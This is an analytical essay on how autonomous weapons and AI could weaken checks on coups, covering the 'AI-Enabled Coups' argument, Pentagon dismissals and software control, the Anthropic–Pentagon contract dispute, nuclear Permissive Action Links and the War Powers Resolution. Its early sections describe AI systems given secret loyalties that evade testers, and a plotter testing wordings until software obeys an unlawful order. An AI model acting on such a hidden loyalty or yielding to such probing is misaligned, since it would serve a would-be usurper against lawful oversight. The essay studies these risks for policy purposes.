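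This helps explain why both sides cared so much about a short video that repeated settled law. A soldier who already knew the law learned from the video that everyone else had been reminded of it too, which might make refusing feel less lonely.

If a hundred drones run the same software and receive the same order, they will all comply or all refuse, apart from malfunctions and differences in what their sensors detect. They therefore count as one decision-maker. Even if designers trained the software to refuse some orders, someone planning a coup who had a copy could privately test different wordings until it obeyed. Testing a human officer this way would be unsafe because the officer might report the plot.

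### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take power without the cooperation of many others. The danger it describes comes from people. In *46*, a podcast interview with Davidson, Filan (2025) likewise introduces it as humans using AI to stage a coup, not as machines rebelling.

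*AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government, and that either group can refuse. AI that could do this work would remove that dependence, and its owners could make it loyal to one person. The paper describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies as the most likely to attempt such a coup, and says one could happen in an established democracy.

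The report identifies three ways AI could help someone stage a coup. A leader might openly make an institution's AI workforce loyal to himself. In an army, this could mean software that puts the President's commands above the law. Someone who builds or modifies the software might instead give it a secret loyalty that testers would struggle to find, so the machines would serve the lawful government until the day of the coup. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to systems better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

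An openly loyal autonomous force would most directly threaten the check that people provide, because it reduces *n* in the model to the few who control the software. It could also influence the remaining human commanders. If they know that the President's drones will keep obeying him, they have more reason to expect him to win and less reason to resist. The tank crews in Moscow could hear Yeltsin and talk to the crowd, so their behavior could show other officers that the plotters were losing control. Drones would give no such sign, so a small autonomous force might bring a much larger human army over to its side.

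The argument depends on abilities that AI may gain at different times. It is mainly about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. The drones reported from Ukraine find and attack targets, but they do not arrest legislators, guard prisoners or run ministries. A President who wanted to govern without consent would still need many people for that work unless other machines could do it. A narrower operation, such as keeping Congress out of the Capitol for a day, would need much less. Even existing weapons might be enough if the threat of an attack kept everyone away.

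### Whether soldiers are a reliable check

One objection is that soldiers often obey unlawful orders, as most of those whom Calley ordered to shoot did. If each of ten indispensable people has a 1 percent chance of refusing, together they stop only about one unlawful order in ten, so removing them sacrifices little protection. Well-made machines might even behave better. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, points out that soldiers are themselves "autonomous" systems whose judgment nobody can fully control. Armies trust them because training and responsible command make them likely to follow the laws of war. In his view, a machine should be acceptable if it can be shown to comply at least as reliably as a soldier.

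His standard is sensible for battlefield conduct. It would not protect Congress, because drones could keep its members out of the Capitol without violating the laws of war. It also relies on responsible command, and in a coup the commander is the source of the danger.

The record of soldiers' obedience weakens the case for relying on them to refuse, but does not remove it. Soldiers who would kill foreign villagers in a war may still refuse to fire on a crowd in their own capital, as the Moscow plotters found. A leader also cannot know in advance who will refuse, and anyone he approaches can expose the plan. Those risks will stop some leaders from ever giving the order. Nobody can count those cases, so the record of orders given and obeyed probably understates how much the risk of refusal or exposure deters leaders.

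### Maintainers, suppliers and analysts

An autonomous force's mechanics, suppliers and analysts could also refuse to help, and a hundred drones might need dozens of them. But not all of them would be as strong a check as soldiers, because many would not know what an attack was for.

The mechanics' power to stop an operation by striking depends heavily on how long the drones are needed. Suppose a hundred drones are armed and ready when every mechanic walks out, and a tenth of the remaining drones break down each day. After three days, as long as the Moscow coup lasted, about 73 still work. After thirty days, about 4 do. The strike would take effect too slowly to prevent a quick seizure of power, but it could make a long occupation impossible. A leader could also prepare for a strike by storing spare drones, or end it by hiring replacements once his rivals had given up.

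Analysts would have little information to withhold if the target were the Capitol. The people best placed to stop a quick operation would be those who can still disable the drones after learning what the operation is for. They might include a communications technician who could cut off the drones' orders or an engineer who could disable their software. Whether anyone can do this depends on how the military has designed the system. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that the companies that supply the AI cannot.

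## From choosing officers to buying and configuring software

Civilians have traditionally kept the military responsive by choosing which officers to commission, promote and remove. When software assigns targets and guides weapons, civilians can also shape the force by deciding what the software must do, who may change it and who can turn it off. The law gives the Senate a formal role in choosing officers but no comparable role for software.

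### How civilians choose officers

An officer's career begins with a commission, the President's formal grant of authority. The President can appoint Army lieutenants and captains without the Senate's consent but needs it for majors and above. A commission also protects its holder, because outside wartime the President cannot expel an officer from the service without a court-martial or another legal proceeding. A general whom the newspapers call "fired" has usually been removed from a post but still holds a commission.

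To rise further, an officer needs a recommendation from a promotion board, a panel of more senior officers who read the candidates' records. The board's list goes through the service's civilian secretary and the Secretary of Defense to the President. Civilians can take a name off the list but ordinarily cannot add someone the board passed over. The law keeps the board's deliberations secret, although the names sent to the Senate are public. Senators approve most of these lists without debate, but a single senator can delay them. In 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville delayed more than 400 promotions for months to protest the Pentagon's abortion policy.

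Three- and four-star rank comes with a particular post. The President nominates an officer for the post, and the Senate Armed Services Committee publicly questions nominees for the most important ones. An officer who loses such a post generally has 60 days to find another at the same rank, or else he drops back, usually to two stars, or retires. Civilians can therefore end a general's career by removing him from his post, without proving misconduct. The Senate votes on a permanent successor but not on the removal, and an acting successor can do the job in the meantime.

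### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

By April 2026 Hegseth had fired more than a dozen generals and admirals, according to Noury (2026), in *Hegseth asks Army's top general to retire, fires two others*. The best-known removals appear in a list by Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, which gives an official reason for only a few of them:

| Officer | Post | Removed | Official reason in Cook's list |
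|---|---|---|---|
| General Charles Q. Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | February 2025 | "not the right man for the moment" |
| Admiral Lisa Franchetti | Chief of Naval Operations | February 2025 | – |
| General James Slife | Air Force vice chief of staff | February 2025 | – |
| General Timothy Haugh | Head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command | April 2025 | – |
| Vice Admiral Shoshana Chatfield | US representative to NATO's military committee | April 2025 | "loss of confidence in her ability to lead" |
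| Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse | Head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | August 2025 | – |
| Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore | Navy Reserve chief | August 2025 | – |
| Rear Admiral Milton Sands | Head of Naval Special Warfare Command | August 2025 | – |
| General Randy George | Army chief of staff | April 2026 | – |
| Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia | Chief planner of the Joint Staff | October 2026 | – |

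Hegseth also dismissed senior military lawyers. Other officers announced their own early departures, including General David Allvin, who was halfway through his term as Air Force chief of staff. In September 2026 Hegseth confirmed that he would cut a fifth of all generals and admirals by the start of 2027.

Reports conflict on why Sylvia was removed. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) gives the alleged leak as the reason. An anonymous source told ABC News that Sylvia's superiors lacked confidence in him, and Cook calls the reason unclear. If he did leak secrets, any Secretary might have removed him.

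Hegseth asked George to retire on April 2, 2026, five weeks into the war with Iran, when George had more than a year left in his term. The Department gave no reason, according to The Standard's *US Army chief of staff fired by Hegseth, sources say*, but an official told Noury that the Pentagon wanted a leader aligned with Hegseth's and Trump's vision for the Army. A spokesman described the acting replacement, General Christopher LaNeve, as "completely trusted by Secretary Hegseth" to carry out that vision.

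On one reading, this is ordinary civilian control. The public elected Trump, and he cannot carry out a defense policy through generals who work against it. Truman's dismissal of MacArthur is a standard example of a President asserting this control. The choice of LaNeve, Hegseth's former military aide, was not unusual, since George had been the senior military adviser to the previous Secretary of Defense.

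On the other reading, Hegseth is selecting officers for personal loyalty. Military officials told the New York Times that his quarrel with George was "not rooted in substantive differences" over Army policy, according to Weber's *Hegseth ousts top Army officer, expanding purge*. One source of friction was Hegseth's decision to block the promotion of four officers, two of them Black and two of them women. He had pressed George and the Army's civilian secretary, Dan Driscoll, for months to remove them from a list of future one-star generals. George and Driscoll refused because of the officers' records, according to a report carried in Ya Libnan's *Hegseth fires US Army Chief of Staff amid battle with its leaders* (2026).

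The promotion dispute is better evidence of selection for loyalty than LaNeve's appointment, because a board had already judged the four officers and the Army's leaders vouched for them. But the accounts come from unnamed officials, some of whom probably sided with George. They also don't show that Hegseth wanted loyalty to himself rather than to a policy. Each reading could be true of some dismissals, and all of the dismissals could be lawful under either. When the Department gives no reason, the officers who remain have to guess why a colleague was dismissed, and some will guess that it was for disagreeing.

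A Secretary's power over personnel is limited because the President appoints and removes service secretaries, including Driscoll. "Hegseth can't fire Driscoll, so he's going to make his life hell," an administration official told the Washington Post in April. Driscoll announced his resignation in August.

### Who decides what the software does

A new general can change a force only by getting other people to act differently. New software can change a hundred drones directly, so the power to approve, install or switch off that software resembles the power to appoint and dismiss. The offices that hold this power vary between programs, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

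| Decision | Who usually makes it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: what the software must do | A military service or a joint program office | Congress, through budget papers and briefings |
| Contract terms | Contracting officers, following the Secretary's policy | Congress and auditors on request, and courts if a company sues |
| Test and evaluation | The program's testers and, for major programs, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Congress, through the Director's reports |
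| Authority to operate: permission to run on military networks | A designated senior official | Inspectors and auditors on request |
| Releasing an update | The program office, often with the contractor | Inspectors and auditors, if someone has kept records |
| Holding the signing keys | The program office or the contractor | Inspectors and auditors, if they know to ask |
| Switching the system off | The commander, an operator or whoever runs the network | Inspectors and auditors, usually afterwards |

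Outsiders see the most during testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a Senate-confirmed civilian, and a major weapon cannot enter full production until the Director has reported to Congress on its tests. But the report covers only the version the testers tried. If an engineer later lowers the drones' launcher threshold, Congress may still be relying on results from the old setting.

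The official who grants a system an authority to operate accepts the risk that hackers could break into it or that it could expose other systems on the network. Despite the name, the official does not decide whether a commander has a lawful reason to use the system.

The signing keys determine whose software the drones will accept. Before releasing an update, the key holder uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the update's contents. Each drone stores a matching public key, which can verify the signature but cannot produce one. If anybody alters the update afterwards, even by one character, the signature no longer matches and the drone rejects it. Loading code onto the drones therefore requires the secret key, and anyone who has it can load code that no tester has seen, unless another safeguard prevents it.

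The key holder is thus an intermediary who, like a squadron commander, can refuse. If a company holds the only key, the Secretary needs its cooperation to change the drones' targets, but if an officer holds it, the Secretary needs only that officer's cooperation and can replace him.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate any of these decisions, but the Secretary can halt an investigation that touches sensitive operational plans. The law then requires notice to Congress. Courts usually get involved only when someone with a legal injury sues, and a person who doesn't know that a setting has changed is unlikely to sue.

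### New rules for buying and changing software

In mid-2026, Hegseth issued a memo creating a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The office reports directly to the Secretary, whereas a service would ordinarily buy drones under its own acquisition chief, a Senate-confirmed civilian. The new arrangement may be faster, and Congress can at least identify the office to question. But it leaves fewer officials between the Secretary and the people who write the requirements. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would also have buying powers.

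A separate instruction governs how the Department develops software. Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, signed it on August 31, and it took effect on September 8. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", test it as they would handwritten code, and remain accountable for it. They must also record the AI models, versions and major datasets they used.

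If an AI coding tool rewrites the part of a drone's software that aborts an attack, someone must therefore approve the new version. That should catch some dangerous errors, and the records would help an inspector trace one that got through. MeriTalk also reports that developers may use only AI services that let designated authorities audit and monitor that use.

The instruction protects more against faulty code than against misuse. Reviewers look for security weaknesses, logical errors and safety problems, so code that closes off the Capitol exactly as ordered could pass. The special approval rule covers only AI-generated changes, so it would not apply if an engineer lowered the launcher threshold by hand, although ordinary testing rules might.

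There are good reasons for NSPM-11's rule that no supplier may be able to disable or alter the military's AI systems. A company with a remote off switch could stop a lawful operation because of a billing dispute or pressure from a foreign government, and a hacker who broke into the company might use the switch too. But software needs updates and some means of shutting it down, so the Department would have to control both itself. Everyone able to stop the system would then probably work for the Secretary or under a contract that the Secretary could end.

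### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

NSPM-11 followed a public fight over contract terms. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the Department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

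That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations, drawing on months of emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael. On January 9, 2026, during the negotiations, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

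Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might compel it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

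The Pentagon argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses the software it buys, because voters can remove a President and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses a company's management. It also argues that if each supplier could forbid certain lawful operations, commanders would have to plan around different rules from each company, and might discover during a war that a tool would not do what they needed. Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints.

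Amodei replied that the Department, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

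"Veto" poorly describes a refusal to sell when the buyer can go elsewhere, as Hegseth said he could. The word fits better when no other product is good enough or when the supplier can stop its product during an operation. Anthropic could not stop Claude during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's limits were purely contractual, that it had no backdoor, and that it could not directly see how the Department used Claude. Anthropic might never have learned of a breach, so its policy was a weak check on misuse.

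The Pentagon has a stronger case against Anthropic's argument that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Testing could settle whether Claude is unreliable, and that objection would lapse if the model improved, but no test could settle an objection based on values. A company may decline work on such grounds, but its values are not a substitute for law, because they apply only to its own products and new management could abandon them.

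Courts have disagreed over whether the government could do more than choose another supplier. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation at issue in the California case and issued a permanent injunction, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a proper hearing and exceeded the Secretary's authority. The government had earlier relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a backdoor into its models, but then backed away from it. Her order does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

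On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different statute. The statute in the California case required a risk from "an adversary", while this one covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might stop Claude from doing work the contract allowed, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

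The courts were partly considering different stages in the software's development and use. Anthropic cannot access a model the Department is already running, but it decides how to train the next one, so the majority's concern about future versions is consistent with the finding that there is no backdoor. But the majority reads "manipulate" very broadly, since almost every developer trains its models to refuse something. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

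For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but the Washington ruling does not ban it from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, however.

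### Hearings for generals, but not for settings

Control over the armed forces has moved only partly from officers to software. Hegseth would have little reason to replace so many generals if their cooperation no longer mattered. But he treated his fight with Anthropic over a contract clause as a question of who commands the military. His power over personnel also gives him influence over software, because he can choose many of the people who buy it, approve it and control access to it.

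Choosing a commander gets more public scrutiny than configuring software. If Trump nominates a general to lead Autonomous Warfare Command, senators can ask him in public whether he would carry out an order to close the Capitol. But nobody has to hold a hearing if an engineer later changes which buildings the command's drones may approach. Some secrecy is necessary, since an enemy who knew the drones' settings could disguise its launchers, but the Pentagon should still brief Congress behind closed doors.

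The emails between Amodei and Michael entered the court record because the Department and its supplier disagreed and the supplier could afford to sue. When a program office and a contractor agree on a software setting, neither has a reason to go to court.

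## Permissive Action Links and the locking of nuclear weapons

The United States has used Permissive Action Links (PALs) since the early 1960s, when it began fitting them to its nuclear weapons in Europe. A PAL is a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The PAL is the closest existing model for a lock on autonomous weapons, and its history shows which kinds of misuse such a lock can prevent.

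### American bombs on German aircraft

By 1960 the United States had assigned nuclear weapons to allied forces in Europe as well as to its own. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody until hostilities began, but some allied planes were ready to take off with the bombs already loaded.

In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one airfield, Agnew found German pilots in virtual control of fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs. American control depended on one young American sentry with a gun. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The sentry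 was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In another version, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The committee called this kind of custody "fictional". According to declassified records reprinted by OpEdNews, it asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied planes. It also worried that front-line commanders might fire nuclear weapons on their own initiative if a stronger conventional force overran them. Its report, which reached the State Department in early 1961, proposed new ways to arm and disarm the weapons.

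A few years earlier, Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND research institute, had proposed putting "locks" on the weapons themselves. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) also recommended more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of an authorized attack. Engineers at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a nuclear weapon's non-nuclear parts, designed a lock, and by January 1961 Agnew had described a prototype.

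### What Kennedy ordered

The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* shows that President Kennedy issued a memorandum in April 1961 on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. That August, during the Berlin crisis, he asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to give the subject urgent attention.

In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options for which nuclear weapons to fit with locks. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft that stood on alert. The widest covered all nuclear weapons assigned to allied forces in NATO and all American weapons sent to Europe for NATO's use, including those in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that the widest option would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

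Kennedy chose the widest option. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated June 6, committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", whether American or allied troops held them. It required McNamara to submit a schedule for installing the locks and the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced ones. It did not order locks for the missiles and bombers based in the United States.

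Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably give decisive protection against a single deranged person and would deter troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or battle. The equipment could not guarantee that a stolen weapon would be useless, which would require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to get around the lock.

The United States was slow to install PALs on its nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none, so the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program priority over almost everything else. But when two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the Secretary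 of Defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no PAL. The military took another two years to install the rest.

### How the lock works

In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin describes the PAL as a cryptographic combination lock. He writes that the people it is meant to stop include enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies, and that allies were the original reason for it. The details of modern locks are secret, but the general design is public.

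To explode, a typical weapon must charge a device that stores electricity and then release the charge into its detonators. In Agnew's prototype, a small decoder deep inside the weapon interrupted the arming circuits, so the charge could not build up. A cable ran from the decoder to a socket that the crew could reach. The crew connected a control unit to the socket and entered the code. If the code was correct, the decoder closed the circuits.

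Entering the code for a Permissive Action Link only makes it possible to arm the weapon. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017) describes separate sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the expected sequence of spin, gravity and changes in altitude. These sensors guard against accidents, such as a bomb falling off a truck. The codes that the President carries prove to the military that an order comes from the President, but they do not unlock any weapon.

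Engineers improved the locks in stages, though public accounts differ on some details:

| Lock | Digits in the code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3, later 4 | Two people could each know half of a four-digit combination |
| Category A | 4 | Electromechanical switch for missiles, opened with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 | For bombs, with remote control from the cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
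| Category C | 6 | Too many wrong codes disabled the weapon |
| Category D | 6 | Accepted several codes, including some for training and some for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

Limiting the number of tries matters as much as lengthening the code. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. A lock can also disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, so that it has to go back to the factory. If a six-digit lock does this after, say, five wrong codes, the thief's chance of guessing correctly is five in a million.

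A thief might also try to wire around the lock. Early locks were vulnerable to this, so designers buried later ones deeper in the weapon and made the weapon disable itself if anyone tampered with it. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one of the newer weapons without its code. Replacing the older locks took time, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical ones.

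### The always/never dilemma

Military commanders resisted the locks. *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, 2005) covers this opposition and Agnew's work on the PAL with Don Cotter of Sandia. One worry was that hurriedly installed equipment might make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the devices were too simple to reduce reliability, but conceded that a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive.

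Feaver calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". A nuclear weapon must always work when the President properly orders its use, or an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by striking first. It must never work otherwise, because even one accidental or unauthorized explosion could start a nuclear war. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

An artillery unit near the border may have nuclear shells while only a distant headquarters has the code. If the enemy destroys the headquarters before it sends the code, the unit cannot fire even if the President wants it to. Giving the unit's commander the code in advance avoids this, but he can then fire without an order when enemy tanks approach. Wiesner suggested that higher authorities could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapons if circumstances required it. The weapons would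 then be as ready to fire as if they had no lock, and the lock would no longer stop that officer from using them without an order.

Commanders eventually accepted PALs partly because the locks let them scatter weapons across many sites in a crisis and still control their use. An enemy would find it harder to destroy or capture all of the scattered weapons.

The Navy resisted PALs the longest. Its weapons generally had no active PALs at sea, and it switched them on only for certain weapons it brought ashore. It had some good reasons, since no foreign troops guarded its weapons, a ship was hard to capture, and messages might not reach a submerged submarine. A submarine launch required several keys and most of the crew to take part, rather than a code. The Navy was still planning to add coded controls to its missile submarines in 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's memorandum.

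Feaver also warns that strict control can be self-defeating. If a procedure makes it hard for subordinates to do their jobs, they have a reason to find ways around it. If they do, their superiors may not know that the locks are weaker than intended.

### The dispute over the Minuteman code

The best-known alleged workaround involves the Minuteman, a nuclear missile the Air Force keeps in silos in the United States. Kennedy's order did not cover it, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locking it until officials had considered a feasibility report.

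Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. When a congressional committee asked, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

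Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force documents. A 1973 manual shows a panel in the underground launch center with eight code switches, which "under normal conditions" would be set at 00000000. During a launch, a crew member turned a separate switch to unlock the missiles, and the checklist did not include a step for entering a new code first. A 1978 manual does include that step.

According to the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, the change was part of a plan to save money by employing fewer crews. The plan would let one of the two officers in each launch center sleep during a shift. Because a sleeping officer could not watch the other, the command relied on the lock instead to prevent one officer from launching alone. It removed the unlock code from the launch center and arranged to send it with the launch order.

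These documents strongly support Blair's main point, that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. They are less conclusive about whether the unlock code was eight zeros. The 1978 panel had a standard peacetime setting that differed from the wartime code, so zeros on a panel in peacetime do not by themselves prove that zeros unlocked the missiles. The missing checklist step and Blair's experience suggest that they did. The denial might be literally true if the Air Force regarded eight zeros as the absence of a code, but it would then be a misleading answer to Congress.

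Bellovin (2004) objected in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems". A PAL locks the warhead, while the Minuteman code allowed the missile to accept a launch command. The distinction weakens Blair's charge that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, since Kennedy had ordered locks only for weapons in NATO commands. But it does not reduce the risk that missile crews could launch without authorization.

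### What a lock would prevent in an autonomous force

Suppose the military put a similar lock on a hundred armed drones, and only the President could release the code. A squadron commander could no longer start an attack on his own, and a thief could not use a stolen drone without defeating the lock. These protections would be especially useful for drones stored in an unstable country or on an ally's base.

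The lock would not, however, stop the President from using the drones to keep Congress out of the Capitol, because he would release the code. A lock checks whether the code is correct, not whether the order is lawful. A PAL therefore secures obedience to whoever controls the codes, but it does not strengthen institutional control unless the law divides the codes between institutions.

No Permissive Action Link (PAL) would have stopped the kind of order from Nixon that Schlesinger feared in 1974. But a president cannot launch nuclear weapons alone, as Milley told Pelosi. Feaver told senators that questions from the people whose cooperation a president needed would slow him down (The Washington Times, 2017).

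Feaver added in his written testimony that engineers had for decades been able to build a launch system with no people in it, but that every generation of leaders had considered this foolhardy. PALs therefore supplemented people who could still question an order. In an autonomous force, the military might install a similar lock after removing most of those people.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

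Even a PAL's protection against subordinates and thieves would be harder to reproduce in drones. The military can afford to guard each nuclear weapon and seal its lock inside a casing that detects tampering. It could not do that for many thousands of cheap drones, some of which will crash where an enemy can take them apart. A thief may not need to defeat the lock, because he could replace the drone's computer with a cheap one, like the one in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage.

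Large numbers of drones also make the codes harder to manage. If all the drones share one code, a single leak unlocks all of them, but giving each drone its own code means headquarters has to deliver thousands of codes correctly, perhaps during a battle. Category D locks offer a compromise because they accept several codes and let one message unlock a chosen group of weapons.

A nuclear weapon needs unlocking only once, but a drone unit may fly missions for weeks, so a code the President releases for a morning strike on a missile battery could still work in the afternoon, when the commander has found another target. Even nuclear controls are weaker after the first use. War on the Rocks observes that they concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the President authorizes a strike, and argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. Codes for drones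 could expire every few hours, but busy officials might then delegate renewal to a subordinate or a program.

A software lock is also much easier to change. Crews have to visit the launch sites to change the launch codes for Minuteman missiles, where the work can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A software update could change the lock on a hundred drones in minutes. This is useful if a code leaks, but anyone with the signing key could also use an update to remove the lock.

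Finally, an enemy may jam the radio link that carries the codes. Suppose each of a hundred drones must receive a new code every hour to keep attacking, and jamming has a 10 percent chance of blocking each code. After six hours, only about 53 drones would still be able to attack (0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53). If each code lasted six hours instead, about 90 would. But a drone that could not receive an order to stop might then keep attacking for up to six hours, rather than one.

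## The War Powers Resolution and force without soldiers at risk

The *War Powers Resolution* (1973) is the main statutory limit on a President who goes to war without Congress. The U.S. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto, in response to how Presidents had used their power in the Vietnam War. A President who sends forces into "hostilities" must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. But the Resolution does not define hostilities, and lawyers for several Presidents have judged whether they exist largely by the danger to American troops. By that standard, a war fought by machines might not count as hostilities, because it might put American troops in very little danger.

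### How the 60-day clock works

If the President orders aircraft to bomb a foreign army without a declaration of war, he must send Congress a written report within 48 hours giving his reasons, his legal authority, and the expected scope and length of the fighting. This duty applies when forces enter hostilities or are clearly about to. It also applies when forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, or when the President substantially enlarges a combat-equipped force already there. Only actual or imminent hostilities start the 60-day clock.

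The 60-day clock starts when the President submits the report or when it was due, whichever is earlier, so he cannot prevent it from starting by not reporting. When it runs out, he must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorized the fighting or extended the deadline by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops' safety requires it during a prompt withdrawal. A lawyer quoted in CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* says this extension is not "a 30-day blank check" for more fighting.

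The War Powers Resolution states that it gives the President no authority he did not already have. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) points out that this seems to conflict with some people's reading of the 60 days as permission to fight for any reason.

Presidents rarely acknowledge that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock is running. From 1975 to March 2017 they sent Congress 168 reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. Only one, about Cambodia's seizure of the American merchant ship Mayaguez in 1975, cited the clause on hostilities. Omitting the clause does not legally stop the clock, but it lets the President dispute whether a deadline applies.

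### Why Congress cannot easily order a withdrawal

The Resolution also lets Congress order forces out at any time by a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the President. The Supreme Court cast doubt on this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House of Representatives had overruled the executive branch's decision to let an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President, who may veto it.

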